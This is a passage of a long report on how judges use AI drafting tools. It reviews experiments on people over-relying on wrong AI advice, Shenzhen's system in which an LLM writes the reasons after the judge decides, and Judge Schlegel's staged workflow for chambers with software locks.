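| Whole answer correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer as a whole | – | 30% | 26% |

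The forcing functions cut over-reliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole answer, the fall from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function were still much less likely to find the right ingredient than people who had no AI, and the forcing functions reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

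The forcing functions also did not significantly improve performance over all the meals, possibly because they helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. If the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that success rose from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong and fell from about 72% to 67% when it was right. In the earlier inequality, (1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *u*, the gain *c* is then 19 points and the loss *u* is about 5, so the functions would do more harm than good if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the loss could easily be a little larger or smaller, but it shows how an interface can greatly reduce over-reliance without improving the results.

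Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three functions, so answering first was not detectably better than waiting for 30 seconds. That result probably doesn't carry over to court. Thirty seconds is long enough to look at a meal and guess where the carbohydrate is, but a judge who waits 30 seconds for a draft about 1,800 pages of evidence won't have formed a view in that time.

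Users rated the forcing functions as more complex than the immediate explanations, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it often, but neither difference was significant. The researchers divided participants by "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Only the higher-scoring half trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less than the immediate explanations.

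That is surprising, because these people also gained the most. Their acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%, while among the others it fell from 50% to 37%. The second drop was not statistically significant, although the others did find the right ingredient more often. It is also surprising that the strongest complaints came from people who enjoy thinking, since most people seem to dislike effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. Perhaps those who enjoy thinking felt that they didn't need a machine to slow them down, and many judges might feel the same.

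When the AI was wrong, participants performed best in the conditions they trusted and preferred least, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. A court that piloted different versions and chose the one its judges liked most could easily end up with the one that let the most errors through.

Later work supports the general idea of making people do part of the reasoning themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people suggested answers with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left some of the reasoning to the user. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, though, one screen showed everything the user needed to solve the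 problem and check the suggestion.

### Asking what the AI has assumed

A draft ruling is harder to check than a choice of ingredient, because it may contain a dozen decisions about what matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to checking a ruling, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written documents. The five tasks were a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes and a news summary. For each, participants saw source material, a plan of the steps the AI proposed to follow, and a draft based on that plan.

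The researchers put an error into three of the five plans and carried it through to the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps. Participants first rated how ready the output was to use. They then went through one of four versions of a checkpoint, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted participants as over-relying if they accepted a flawed plan or draft in their feedback.

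In the "Assumptions" version, participants picked a step in the plan and said what the AI might have assumed in choosing it, either by selecting a suggested assumption or by writing their own. In the "What-If" version, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third version used both prompts in sequence, and a fourth had only a "Proceed" button.

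For the forklift case, an AI's plan might include the step "Establish when the manager decided to dismiss." With the Assumptions prompt, the judge would ask what the AI had assumed in that step, and might notice that it had relied on the manager's account without checking it. With the What-If prompt, the judge would ask what would follow if the date were wrong.

In the experiment, over-reliance was lowest with Assumptions and highest with What-If, and the difference was statistically significant. The Assumptions group also rejected good drafts least often, though not significantly so, so there was no sign that the prompt just made people suspicious of every draft. Overall mental workload was about the same in all four groups.

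Ghosh and colleagues attribute the result to how much work each question requires. A reader can find an assumption by looking closely at the step that contains it. To answer a What-If question properly, the reader has to imagine a different step and follow its consequences through the rest of the plan. A separate set of 12 interviews gave this explanation some support. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it, and the Assumptions prompt led them back to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Another found What-If more mental work than expected.

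Ghosh and colleagues' design does not rule out a simpler explanation. An LLM wrote the suggested assumptions separately for each step, whereas the What-If questions came from a template. So people in the Assumptions group received specific ideas about what might be wrong, as well as a question, and those ideas may have produced the benefit. If they did, a court couldn't expect the same benefit from a generic box with the question "What does this draft assume?"

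The comparison with the "Proceed" button is also less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. The Assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance significantly compared with the What-If prompt, but not compared with no prompt. What-If did no better than the button, and using both prompts did not significantly improve on either prompt alone.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main result. As printed, it gives the Assumptions group the lowest predicted accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for the group with no prompt. It also predicts higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw results show lower accuracy on them. Both contradictions would disappear if the model's figures were for wrong answers, not right ones as the paper states, and the adjusted figures would then support the Assumptions prompt. This is the likelier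 reading, but the paper presents the two analyses as consistent without explaining the reversal, which is a reason not to rely heavily on this experiment alone.

The study provides only weak evidence for the abstract's claim that users found What-If more helpful. Helpfulness ratings for What-If and Assumptions did not differ significantly, and in the interviews six people preferred Assumptions overall while four preferred What-If. Those who liked What-If said, for instance, that imagining a failed step showed them how much of the plan depended on it. Participants rated the combination of both prompts significantly more helpful than either prompt alone. The combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so users again liked a design for reasons other than its effect on their errors.

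Even a reader who catches the errors may absorb the draft's wording and structure. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write two pieces about a short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one of them. People who saw a fully written answer to an analytical question produced text that was closer to the AI's in wording and sentiment. For a creative task, the AI supplied only key points and a structure. An outline may therefore leave a writer more freedom than a draft, but the difference could also come from the tasks themselves. All the suggestions were also accurate, and borrowing from a good text isn't over-reliance. The researchers excluded another seven participants for using outside tools, apparently by pasting in text from other AI systems.

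Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's. Four people tried it, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. A similar display could show a judge that 90% of an order came from the AI's draft, but not whether the order was right.

### Paying people to be right

People may also accept wrong answers because they have little reason to check them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

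In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they received a wrong answer they followed it 79.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65.3% for people without the chatbot, and it did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

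That acceptance rate is far higher than in the Spanish experiments, where only one person in six accepted the wrong rating in the first study. People who chose to ask the chatbot may have been those who most wanted help, but the kind of error probably explains much of the difference. The Spanish participants had just read seven statements that contradicted the AI, whereas the chatbot's wrong answers to the puzzles already felt right. A weak conclusion in a draft ruling is more like the puzzle answers, because the draft's account of the facts makes the conclusion look natural.

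The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). A full docket may therefore make judges worse at their work without making them defer to AI more, and giving them more time might not be enough to make them check its advice.

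In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the pay and feedback together raised the share who rejected its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. These people also followed its right answers more often, with the rate rising from 87.6% to 92.2%.

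This is the most encouraging result in these experiments because both kinds of error fell, over-reliance from 80.0% to 57.7% and under-reliance from 12.4% to 7.8%. A check that reduces both improves decisions whether the tool is good or bad. The result also shows that the trade-off in the meal experiment, where people caught more of the AI's errors but apparently made less use of its correct advice, can be avoided.

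Even so, people given pay and feedback followed most of the wrong answers, and the bad advice considerably lowered their performance. Their success rate was 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a test puzzle without the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tried paying people and telling them the correct answers in their work on the Wisconsin warning, but found only a small and weakly significant change. Perhaps feedback works better on puzzles, because a person who gets one wrong can see the trap and look out for it in the next, whereas people learn much less from a bail decision that turns out badly.

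### Answering the same question every day

Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment saw a checkpoint five times in about an hour. A judge who used the same tool for four drafts a day, 200 days a year, would see it 800 times a year, and may learn which answer dismisses it fastest. None of the experiments above followed people for months, so they can't show whether the benefits last.

There are reasons to expect the effects of interruptions to fade with repetition. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often ask users to approve an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve such requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It is a position paper that draws on other studies and users' own accounts, and it doesn't measure how quickly attention declines.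 A request to approve a command is also easier to click through than a question that requires a written answer. But written answers can become routine too, for example if a judge pastes in "No contrary evidence found" every time.

To interrupt people less often, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, such as when the AI is uncertain. But this depends on the software detecting when it might be wrong, and judges would not be questioned when the AI is confident but wrong. A court could add some checkpoints at random to catch a few of those errors.

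Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the software became worse at diagnosis without it. If judging is similar, judges who regularly work out an answer before seeing the AI's stay in practice, even in cases where the AI would have given the same answer. A single experiment can't detect this benefit of deciding first.

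### From volunteers to judges

Most of the participants were lay people recruited online. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 12 of the 150 reported any work or study experience in justice. Agudo and colleagues defend this by citing work by Green and Chen in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, and the anchoring experiments with judges also suggest that legal training gives limited protection. But unlike the volunteers, a judge hears from two lawyers with opposing interests. The forklift driver's lawyer will point to the email of 24 March. No one in these experiments argued against the AI, which may have made its errors easier to miss than in a contested case.

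The tasks were also short. Reading seven statements takes a few minutes, so asking people for their own view first adds little work. A judge with 1,800 pages to read might record a guess instead, which would meet the formal requirement of deciding first but give the judge no basis for challenging the draft.

The researchers counted mistakes by using tasks with known answers or by planting errors in the AI's work. Many legal questions have no such answer. Two competent judges may disagree about whether a jury could disbelieve the manager, and neither has made a mistake like missing the main source of carbohydrate. On these questions, disagreeing with the AI more often is not evidence of better judging. Researchers could instead measure whether the judge found the important evidence and dealt with the losing side's best argument. Both are easier to assess than whether the outcome was right.

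Finally, the volunteers did not have to publish reasons under their own names or face an appeal. These pressures might make judges more careful, as pay and feedback did for participants solving the puzzles. They might also make a polished draft more attractive, because it looks like a ruling that an appeals court would uphold. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the participants who received feedback learned immediately whether each answer was right. A trial judge hears from an appeals court only if someone appeals, and that may take a year or more.

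## Shenzhen: the judge decides first and the model writes the reasons

Since 2024, judges in Shenzhen, a city of more than 18 million people in southern China, have used an LLM to write the reasons for their decisions in real cases. The judge first settles the facts, the law and the outcome. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built the system, which also serves the 11 district courts below it.

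### From the case file to the draft

In January 2024, the court began testing software that checks whether a new claim meets the filing requirements. On 28 June it introduced the full system for civil and commercial cases across the city, and it later added administrative and criminal cases. The system covers more than 90% of case types in those fields, according to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (Wu 吴, 2026), a newspaper report on the court's September white paper.

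Much of the software's work comes before the decision. It extracts the parties, dates, sums of money and evidence from the electronic file and indexes the documents, and the judge corrects and adds to the result. The court estimates that this can cut a day of reading to tens of minutes in some situations. Before the hearing, the software lists the disputed issues, drafts an outline for the judge to follow and supplies the relevant law. During the hearing, it analyses what the parties say. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi describes a prolonged loan dispute in which the software picked out inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates. Fu asked the parties about them and resolved the dispute in one hearing.

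After the hearing, the judge gives the system the findings of fact, the law that applies and the result. The model drafts the judgment, including the reasons, in the format the Supreme People's Court prescribes. The judge then edits the draft. According to Newsgd, preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes. The system had helped write 678,000 documents by the end of August 2026.

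The forklift case can illustrate this sequence, although Chinese procedure differs from American procedure. The judge would enter that the manager made the decision on 3 March, that the dismissal was therefore not retaliation, and that the company wins. The model would then write several pages explaining why.

The first step takes less thought if "entering" a finding means confirming it rather than writing it. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處, 2025), in *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, describes a drafting module that works from key information the judge has confirmed. If the software has already extracted "3 March: manager decides to dismiss" from the file, a judge can confirm the entry without asking whose account it comes from. In the Shenzhen sequence, the judge therefore decides before seeing the machine's conclusion but after seeing its selection of facts and issues.

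The court has tried to stop judges from leaving the decision to AI. In *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide drafted for the court and three research institutions, Meng and Liu (孟 and 刘, 2026) warn about judges who simply tell an AI agent to "generate a judgment". They would prohibit suggested rulings and one-click conclusions, and have the software intercept requests for them. They would also require a person to confirm every key decision before the software could continue.

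### Why Liu and Li expect the order to last

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied the Shenzhen court and identified three steps:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
2. The model generates reasons based on that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasons and makes the final judgment.

They expect this pattern to continue however much AI improves, because judges, not machines, are ultimately accountable for judgments. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, likewise told the national legislature in March that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

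Accountability may not be enough to make judges decide before the model writes, though. A judge who asks the model for an answer and signs it is just as accountable as one who decided first. Liu, who teaches law at the University of Hong Kong, also co-wrote the 2026 guide, and its technical blocks would be unnecessary if accountability alone made judges decide for themselves. As models get better, judges will probably be more tempted to ask them for the answer.

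### What 744 cases per judge can show

The court's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (about 50%) more than in 2024. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that this was 261 more than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province. According to Wu, the appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed a judgment or sent it back fell by 65%.

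None of this isolates the effect of the AI. Civil and commercial judges across the city got the system on the same day, so there was no similar group of Shenzhen judges working without it. In its white paper, the court also credits better case management, more specialised trials and efforts to motivate staff.

Early figures suggest another explanation for part of the rise, which is that fewer judges shared the work or the courts changed whom they counted. Newsgd reports that the city's courts closed 87,000 civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024, 31% more than a year before, while cases per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 a month to 49. These figures imply roughly 590 judges, compared with 670 a year earlier.

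The baseline is also uncertain. Calculated from the 2025 figures, the 2024 load was 495 cases per judge, but Newsgd gives a usual load of nearly 600, based on 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year. Measured from 600, the rise to 744 is 24%, about half the claimed increase. The two baselines may differ because one is based on cases closed and the other on cases handled, or because they cover different judges.

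Comparing Shenzhen with the rest of Guangdong doesn't solve the problem, because judges in a rich commercial city may always have closed more cases than their colleagues elsewhere. A better test would compare the change in Shenzhen with the change over the same years in similar cities without the system.

The appeal figures are the best sign that quality did not collapse. If both rates are shares of all decided cases, the share of appeals that succeeded fell by about a third, since 0.35 divided by 0.52 is 0.67. Better decisions are only one possible cause. The system also helps mediators settle disputes, and people who settle seldom appeal. Losing parties may also find a longer, more fluent judgment harder to attack, whether or not it is right. Finally, the Intermediate Court, which hears appeals from the district courts, built the system and uses it, so a draft that convinced the trial judge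 might convince the appeal judges for the same reasons.

Extending the system to other cities could provide the missing comparison. Zheng reported that dozens more cities would get it, and by May 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces had adopted it, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026). 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, gives the same number of trial courts and adds that the Supreme People's Court has built the functions into the national case-handling platform. If the Supreme People's Court chose the next courts at random, researchers could compare them with those still waiting. Volunteers would make a poor comparison, because the first courts to join are likely to have unusually capable staff. In イ's *「深圳市の裁判官、1人当たりの事件数744件」 AI導入で処理件数50%増* (2026), Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues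 that other cities first need people who understand both AI and law.

### Opinions that won't write

Judges in the United States sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". They mean that they have decided the case but, when they try to explain the decision, can't get from the evidence to the result without skipping a step. Sometimes they then change the result.

Suppose the judge in the forklift case is inclined to rule for the company and starts typing, "No reasonable jury could find that the manager decided after 20 March, because". The judge has only the manager's own testimony to finish the sentence with. That looks weak in writing, so the judge goes back to the record for stronger evidence and finds the email of 24 March.

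An LLM would finish the sentence in a second or two. It might write that the manager's testimony was specific and that nothing in the record contradicts it. If the judge had entered the opposite result, the model would have written just as smoothly that a jury could disbelieve an interested witness. Getting stuck gives a judge some evidence that a decision is bad, because it happens more often with bad decisions than with good ones. The judge loses that evidence when a model can finish either opinion.

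In an invented set of 100 decisions, 10 are wrong. Judges who write their own reasons get stuck on 4 of the wrong decisions and correct them, but they also change 1 of the 90 right ones to a wrong one, which leaves 93 right. If a model writes all the reasons and no judge gets stuck, 90 are right. The judges correct none of the wrong decisions and spoil none of the right ones, so *c* and *u* in the earlier inequality are both zero.

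That zero for *u* is an advantage because the Shenzhen model takes the judge's result as given, so it cannot lead a judge to abandon a correct view. The Spanish volunteers who judged three defendants often did so when the AI disagreed with them. Deciding first also removes the risk that the judge will drift towards a machine's proposed outcome, although laboratory evidence for the benefits of this order is mixed. However, a judge who starts out wrong gets professional-looking support for the error. Liu and Li argue from behavioural science research that the three-step pattern may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe.

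### Experiments on writing reasons

*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes two ways legal scholars expect written reasons to discipline a judge. The work of writing them should make the judge deliberate, and providing them makes the judge more accountable. An LLM removes most of the work of writing but leaves the accountability, because a Shenzhen judge still issues a reasoned judgment and the system records each decision along the way.

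The closest test of the first reason predates the court's system. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran three experiments with serving Chinese judges. In the first, some judges received material designed to give them negative feelings about a defendant, and some had to write down their reasons before deciding the case. The material affected the judges who wrote first significantly less than it affected those who decided without writing first.

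In the second experiment, Liu made judges deliberate for a set period before deciding, and this reduced the bias by a similar amount. Perhaps writing helps mainly because it makes the judge spend time on the case. If so, a court with an AI drafter could require the time without requiring the writing. But a judge in an experiment has little else to do during a pause, while a Shenzhen judge, who closes about three cases per working day, could use it to work on the next case.

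The third experiment is the most worrying for Shenzhen. Liu had judges delegate the writing of reasons, much as they do with law clerks, and found that this reinforced their biases. A plausible explanation is that reading a good argument for their own view feels like confirmation, even when they told the writer which view to support.

These results don't transfer directly to AI drafting. The judges in the first experiment wrote before they decided, but a judge who can't write a convincing opinion has usually decided already and may be reluctant to change the decision. Liu also tested whether people could set aside their dislike of a defendant, which is different from noticing a missing email. And a clerk who can't make the argument work may tell the judge, but a model instructed to justify the result is less likely to do so.

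Liu and Li tested their own claim about AI in an experiment, again with real judges, and describe the evidence as mixed. Liu's earlier results make the danger credible, but the mixed results come from a setting closer to Shenzhen's and should carry more weight in judging the practice there. Nobody has yet shown that AI-written reasons have made judges in Shenzhen more biased.

### The reply that judges always rationalised

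The argument so far may make the old way of working look better than it was. Judges could write convincing reasons for bad decisions before they had LLMs. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) confirmed in experiments that improper factors can influence Chinese judges, and then showed that those judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

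Writing reasons is also an imperfect test of a judge's conclusion, because the reasons can leave out an important influence on it. When Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a realistic case to decide, precedent appeared to influence them significantly. The judges spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and usually read the cases first, yet they rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role.

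In many Chinese courts, there was also less judicial writing for AI to replace. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* describes judges in the lowest courts who were so used to brief judgments that many had largely forgotten how to set out reasons properly, while the Supreme People's Court was asking for more detail. For these judges, an AI draft replaces a paragraph or two and may give the losing party more to examine and challenge.

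All this reduces the loss without eliminating it. A test that catches only some bad decisions is still useful, and Liu's first experiment suggests that writing before deciding did catch some. Rationalising a weak decision by hand also takes effort, which must occasionally have made a judge reconsider, and the model removes almost all of that effort.

Editing could partly replace writing as a way for judges to test their conclusions. A judge who reads "nothing in the record contradicts the manager" might question whether that is true. But editing is a weaker prompt than a half-finished sentence, because the draft already supports the judge's decision and has no visible gap. A court that records every step could compare drafts with final judgments and count how often judges change a finding or the result, rather than only the wording. Frequent changes of substance would be good evidence that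 editing still works as a test. If judges almost never reverse a result at the third step, that would not prove the step useless, since most initial decisions may be right.

### Putting a test back

The simplest fix would be to require the judge to write the sentence the decision depends on. In the forklift case, that sentence explains why a jury could not disbelieve the manager. The model could still write the background, the procedural history and the statement of the law, which take up most of a judgment but seldom determine the outcome. This fix has the best support from Liu's experiments, provided that the judge writes the sentence before settling on a result. It would fail if the judge pasted in a sentence from the software's earlier summary.

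A second possibility is to ask the model for reasons for both outcomes. After the judge enters a provisional result, the model would first write the strongest argument for the opposite result, with references to the file. The judge would answer its best point in a few sentences and only then receive the supporting draft. Seeing the supporting draft first could harden the judge's initial view before the judge read the objection.

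The opposing draft would have to use whatever evidence the losing side has, which in the forklift case means the email of 24 March. The judge could then look at page 1,140. This seems a more promising way to find overlooked evidence than asking the judge to write alone, but the model would need to search the whole file again. If it worked only from facts the judge had already confirmed, it would miss the email too. The judge also couldn't determine which side is right just by having two fluent drafts, since the model can argue either way.

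Shenzhen's own rules might prevent the model from arguing against the judge. The guide bans suggested rulings to protect the judge's independence, but a broad reading of the ban could also cover opposing arguments. The model would then be allowed to support a decision but not to question it. A narrower reading seems possible, because an opposing argument is not a recommendation if the judge asks for one in every contested case and the software doesn't say which side should win. The system already challenges judges on smaller matters. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat, it compares information in a case and prompts the judge to resolve doubtful points. Fu's loan dispute shows how useful such a prompt can be before the judge decides.

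Judges need not do the extra reading in every case. If a borrower admits the debt and the amount, there may be no serious argument to put in an opposing draft, and the court could skip the draft. An opposing draft is needed when a finding depends on a disputed witness, or when the proposed reasons omit evidence from the losing side.

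## Judge Schlegel's staged workflow for chambers

A Shenzhen judge chooses the result before the model writes reasons for it, but may base that result on the software's own summary of the file. Scott Schlegel, a judge on the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court, wants judges to read the file before they open the software. His guide, *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), sets out a ten-phase procedure for this. It is now in version 1.1 and has no official force. He wrote it for courts that have no technologist and may have only an ordinary subscription to a tool like ChatGPT. He had appeals in mind, but says trial judges can adapt it to routine motions with few filings.

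The order of the phases reflects a worry Schlegel raises in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, that if a prompt signals a conclusion, the tool tends to build an argument around it. That helps a lawyer, who has a side to argue, but a judge who asks too early may get a polished defence of a first impression.

### From the first reading to the final check

Nobody uses AI in Phase 1. The judge's office reads the briefs and the record, identifies the mistakes the losing side says the trial court made, does some legal research, settles the direction of the analysis and decides whether the case suits AI. Schlegel considers this phase the most important and sums it up as "do your job" (quoted in Butler, 2025, *Augmenting justice*).

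This resembles a decide-first order but is looser, because the guide calls for only a direction at this point. The judge needs a firm position only by the start of Phase 5, after reading an AI memo and several AI arguments. The guide's checklist has no item for recording what the judge thought before reading them. A judge who wrote "Deny" at the end of Phase 1 could later see whether the AI had changed that answer, and ask why.

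In Phase 2, the model writes a neutral bench memo, meaning one with no conclusions. In his sample prompts, Schlegel asks for both sides' arguments, a timeline, a list of disputed and undisputed facts, and a list of exhibits with what each party claims they prove. The two lists would help in the forklift case. The first should show the date of the manager's decision as disputed, and the second should include the email of 24 March if the driver's lawyer cited it.

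Schlegel calls Phase 3 the "AI alignment test", by which he means checking that the model has understood the case. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. The judge asks the model for the strongest argument supporting the trial court's ruling and then for the best counterargument. The judge also asks which facts one party emphasises and the other ignores, and which arguments appear only in the reply, but does not ask which side should win.

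A judge must already know the case to grade these answers, so Phase 3 depends on Phase 1. Phase 3 also shows the judge the best argument against their leaning before any draft exists. In The Geek in Review's *Bot Overlords, Deepfakes, and the Weight of the Robe* (2026), a podcast interview, Schlegel explains the test as a way for judges to make sure they are directing the analysis rather than being led by the AI.

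In Phase 4, staff keep a log of the model's errors, including the kinds of argument it handled poorly and the factual claims the record doesn't support. Over time, the log could help a court estimate *a*, the share of outputs that are right. But staff can log only the errors they notice, so the estimate would be too high, and a short log could mean either that the model made few errors or that staff missed them.

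The model starts drafting the ruling in Phase 5, once the judge has taken a position. Schlegel's sample prompt states the outcome and leaves a blank after "for the following reasons", so the judge supplies the reasons, unlike in Shenzhen. Another prompt tells the model to list any alleged error the draft has missed and ask the judge how to address it. In the interview, Schlegel says judges should never give a model the briefs and ask for a first draft. But he lets AI write first drafts of his own articles, which he then edits for half an hour, so he objects to handing over a decision rather than to AI drafting itself.

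Phase 6 adjusts the style. In Phase 7, the model reviews the draft for doubtful citations, overstatement and missed procedural requirements. In Phase 8, staff run the citations through a legal database, and a person confirms that the record supports every factual statement. This check would work better on "the manager testified that he decided on 3 March" than on "nothing in the record contradicts him", because the person can confirm the first by turning to the page with the testimony but would have to search all 1,800 pages to confirm the second. The last two phases are a monthly review and a shared library of prompts that worked.

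### Locking the tools

A busy office can skip any of these steps. The two federal judges whose staff had used AI on faulty orders said the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. One of them, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant and that posting the draft was "a lapse in human oversight". In October 2026, the federal Fifth Circuit, which is not Schlegel's court, removed a Mississippi judge from the case in which Wingate had issued an order with invented material, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

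Schlegel, in *The Order of Work*, proposes software that would enforce the sequence across a whole court. It would connect to the court's case management system and keep each set of tools locked until a person had completed the previous step. His example, a summary judgment motion in a commercial dispute, goes only as far as the organised record, so the last two rows of the table apply his general description to the same motion.

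| Point in the case | Available | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Party files the motion | Checks on rules, page limits and deadlines; citation check; links to cited cases and exhibits | Timelines, summaries, bench memo, drafting |
| Reviewer certifies an initial analysis | Timeline of the disputed performance, competing arguments, exhibit summaries, neutral bench memo | Any assessment of the merits; drafting |
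| Judge sets a direction and agrees to drafting help | Draft of the chosen ruling in the judge's style | Any choice of outcome by the software |
| Draft is ready | Search of the court's earlier opinions for conflicts | Any decision on whether to follow an earlier case |

Suppose a supplier of machine parts wants payment and says the parts arrived on time, while the buyer says they came a week late. At first, the clerk can click from the supplier's brief to the delivery receipt, but has to read the receipt without a summary and work out whether it proves the date. After the clerk certifies an initial analysis, the software can put the receipt and the buyer's complaint on one timeline, but it still doesn't assess whether a jury could believe the buyer.

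The clerk then discusses the motion with the judge, who is also supposed to have reviewed the record. If the judge says "deny, because nobody signed the receipt", the drafting tools become available and the model writes that ruling. The final search might turn up an earlier opinion in which the court accepted an unsigned receipt. The judge would have to follow that opinion, distinguish it or overrule it.

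The first lock would disrupt current habits more than the second. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post story by Wu, reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, usually starts preparing for a hearing with an AI-generated timeline, which he says would take a clerk 30 minutes to an hour to make. The first lock would withhold that timeline until somebody had read the filings. Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft the ruling too, but he already satisfies the second lock because he does this only after deciding, and only in areas of law he knows well.

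Schlegel's court is now building its own AI tools. According to Merken's *Un tribunal de Louisiane achète des serveurs d'IA*, it bought two servers for about $65,000 each and will begin with the intake of filings and compliance checks. Help with bench memos may follow. The plans Merken reports match the first row of the table but don't include the locks.

### What a click can certify

A reviewer could unlock the bench memo by clicking "I have completed an initial analysis" without having done one. The hundredth certification will probably get less thought than the first, for the same reasons that people tire of approving an AI agent's requests. In the interview, Schlegel predicts that the ten steps will probably become three once a judge knows them by rote, but he doesn't say which three. If they are the memo, the draft and the citation check, the judge will have dropped the reading and the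 counterarguments, which are the parts that test the conclusion.

The lock would still help if the reviewer clicked without thinking, because the memo would contain no recommendation and the drafting tools would stay closed until the judge chose a direction. The click also records who certified the analysis. If the system logged the time, a court could identify a clerk who certified an analysis of 1,800 pages after four minutes. Because the lock covers only the court's software, the court would also need a rule about outside tools such as public chatbots.

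A better gate would require the judge to type a few lines stating the question that decides the motion, a provisional answer and the strongest evidence against that answer. The gate would then be a cognitive forcing function, and staff could later compare the entry with the ruling. In Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments*, Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes going further and putting questions to the judge during drafting.

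### Whose analysis comes first

In the court-wide version, a law clerk or a member of the central staff certifies the initial analysis. The judge is supposed to have read the record before setting a direction, but no lock enforces this. The software would therefore let a judge hear the clerk's view, read the AI memo and agree with both without having read the record.

In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), Los Angeles County District Attorney Nathan Hochman warns that even a human clerk's tentative view greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A spokesman for the county's court responds that research attorneys and clerks have long helped with analysis and drafting without replacing the judge's decision. The spokesman is right that the problem is older than AI, but it can still do harm.

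Dominguez Braswell's practice is a better reply. *Judges On AI* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) describes studying the issues and forming a preliminary view before reading a clerk's bench memo, then using the memo and discussions with the clerk to test the assumptions of both judge and clerk. AI is often used at the same stage, between the judge's first analysis and the final verification. Schlegel's software could enforce this order by hiding the clerk's view and the memo until the judge had entered a provisional answer. The judge and clerk would then read the case independently. If each had a 30% chance of missing the email of 24 March, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss it only 9% of the time.

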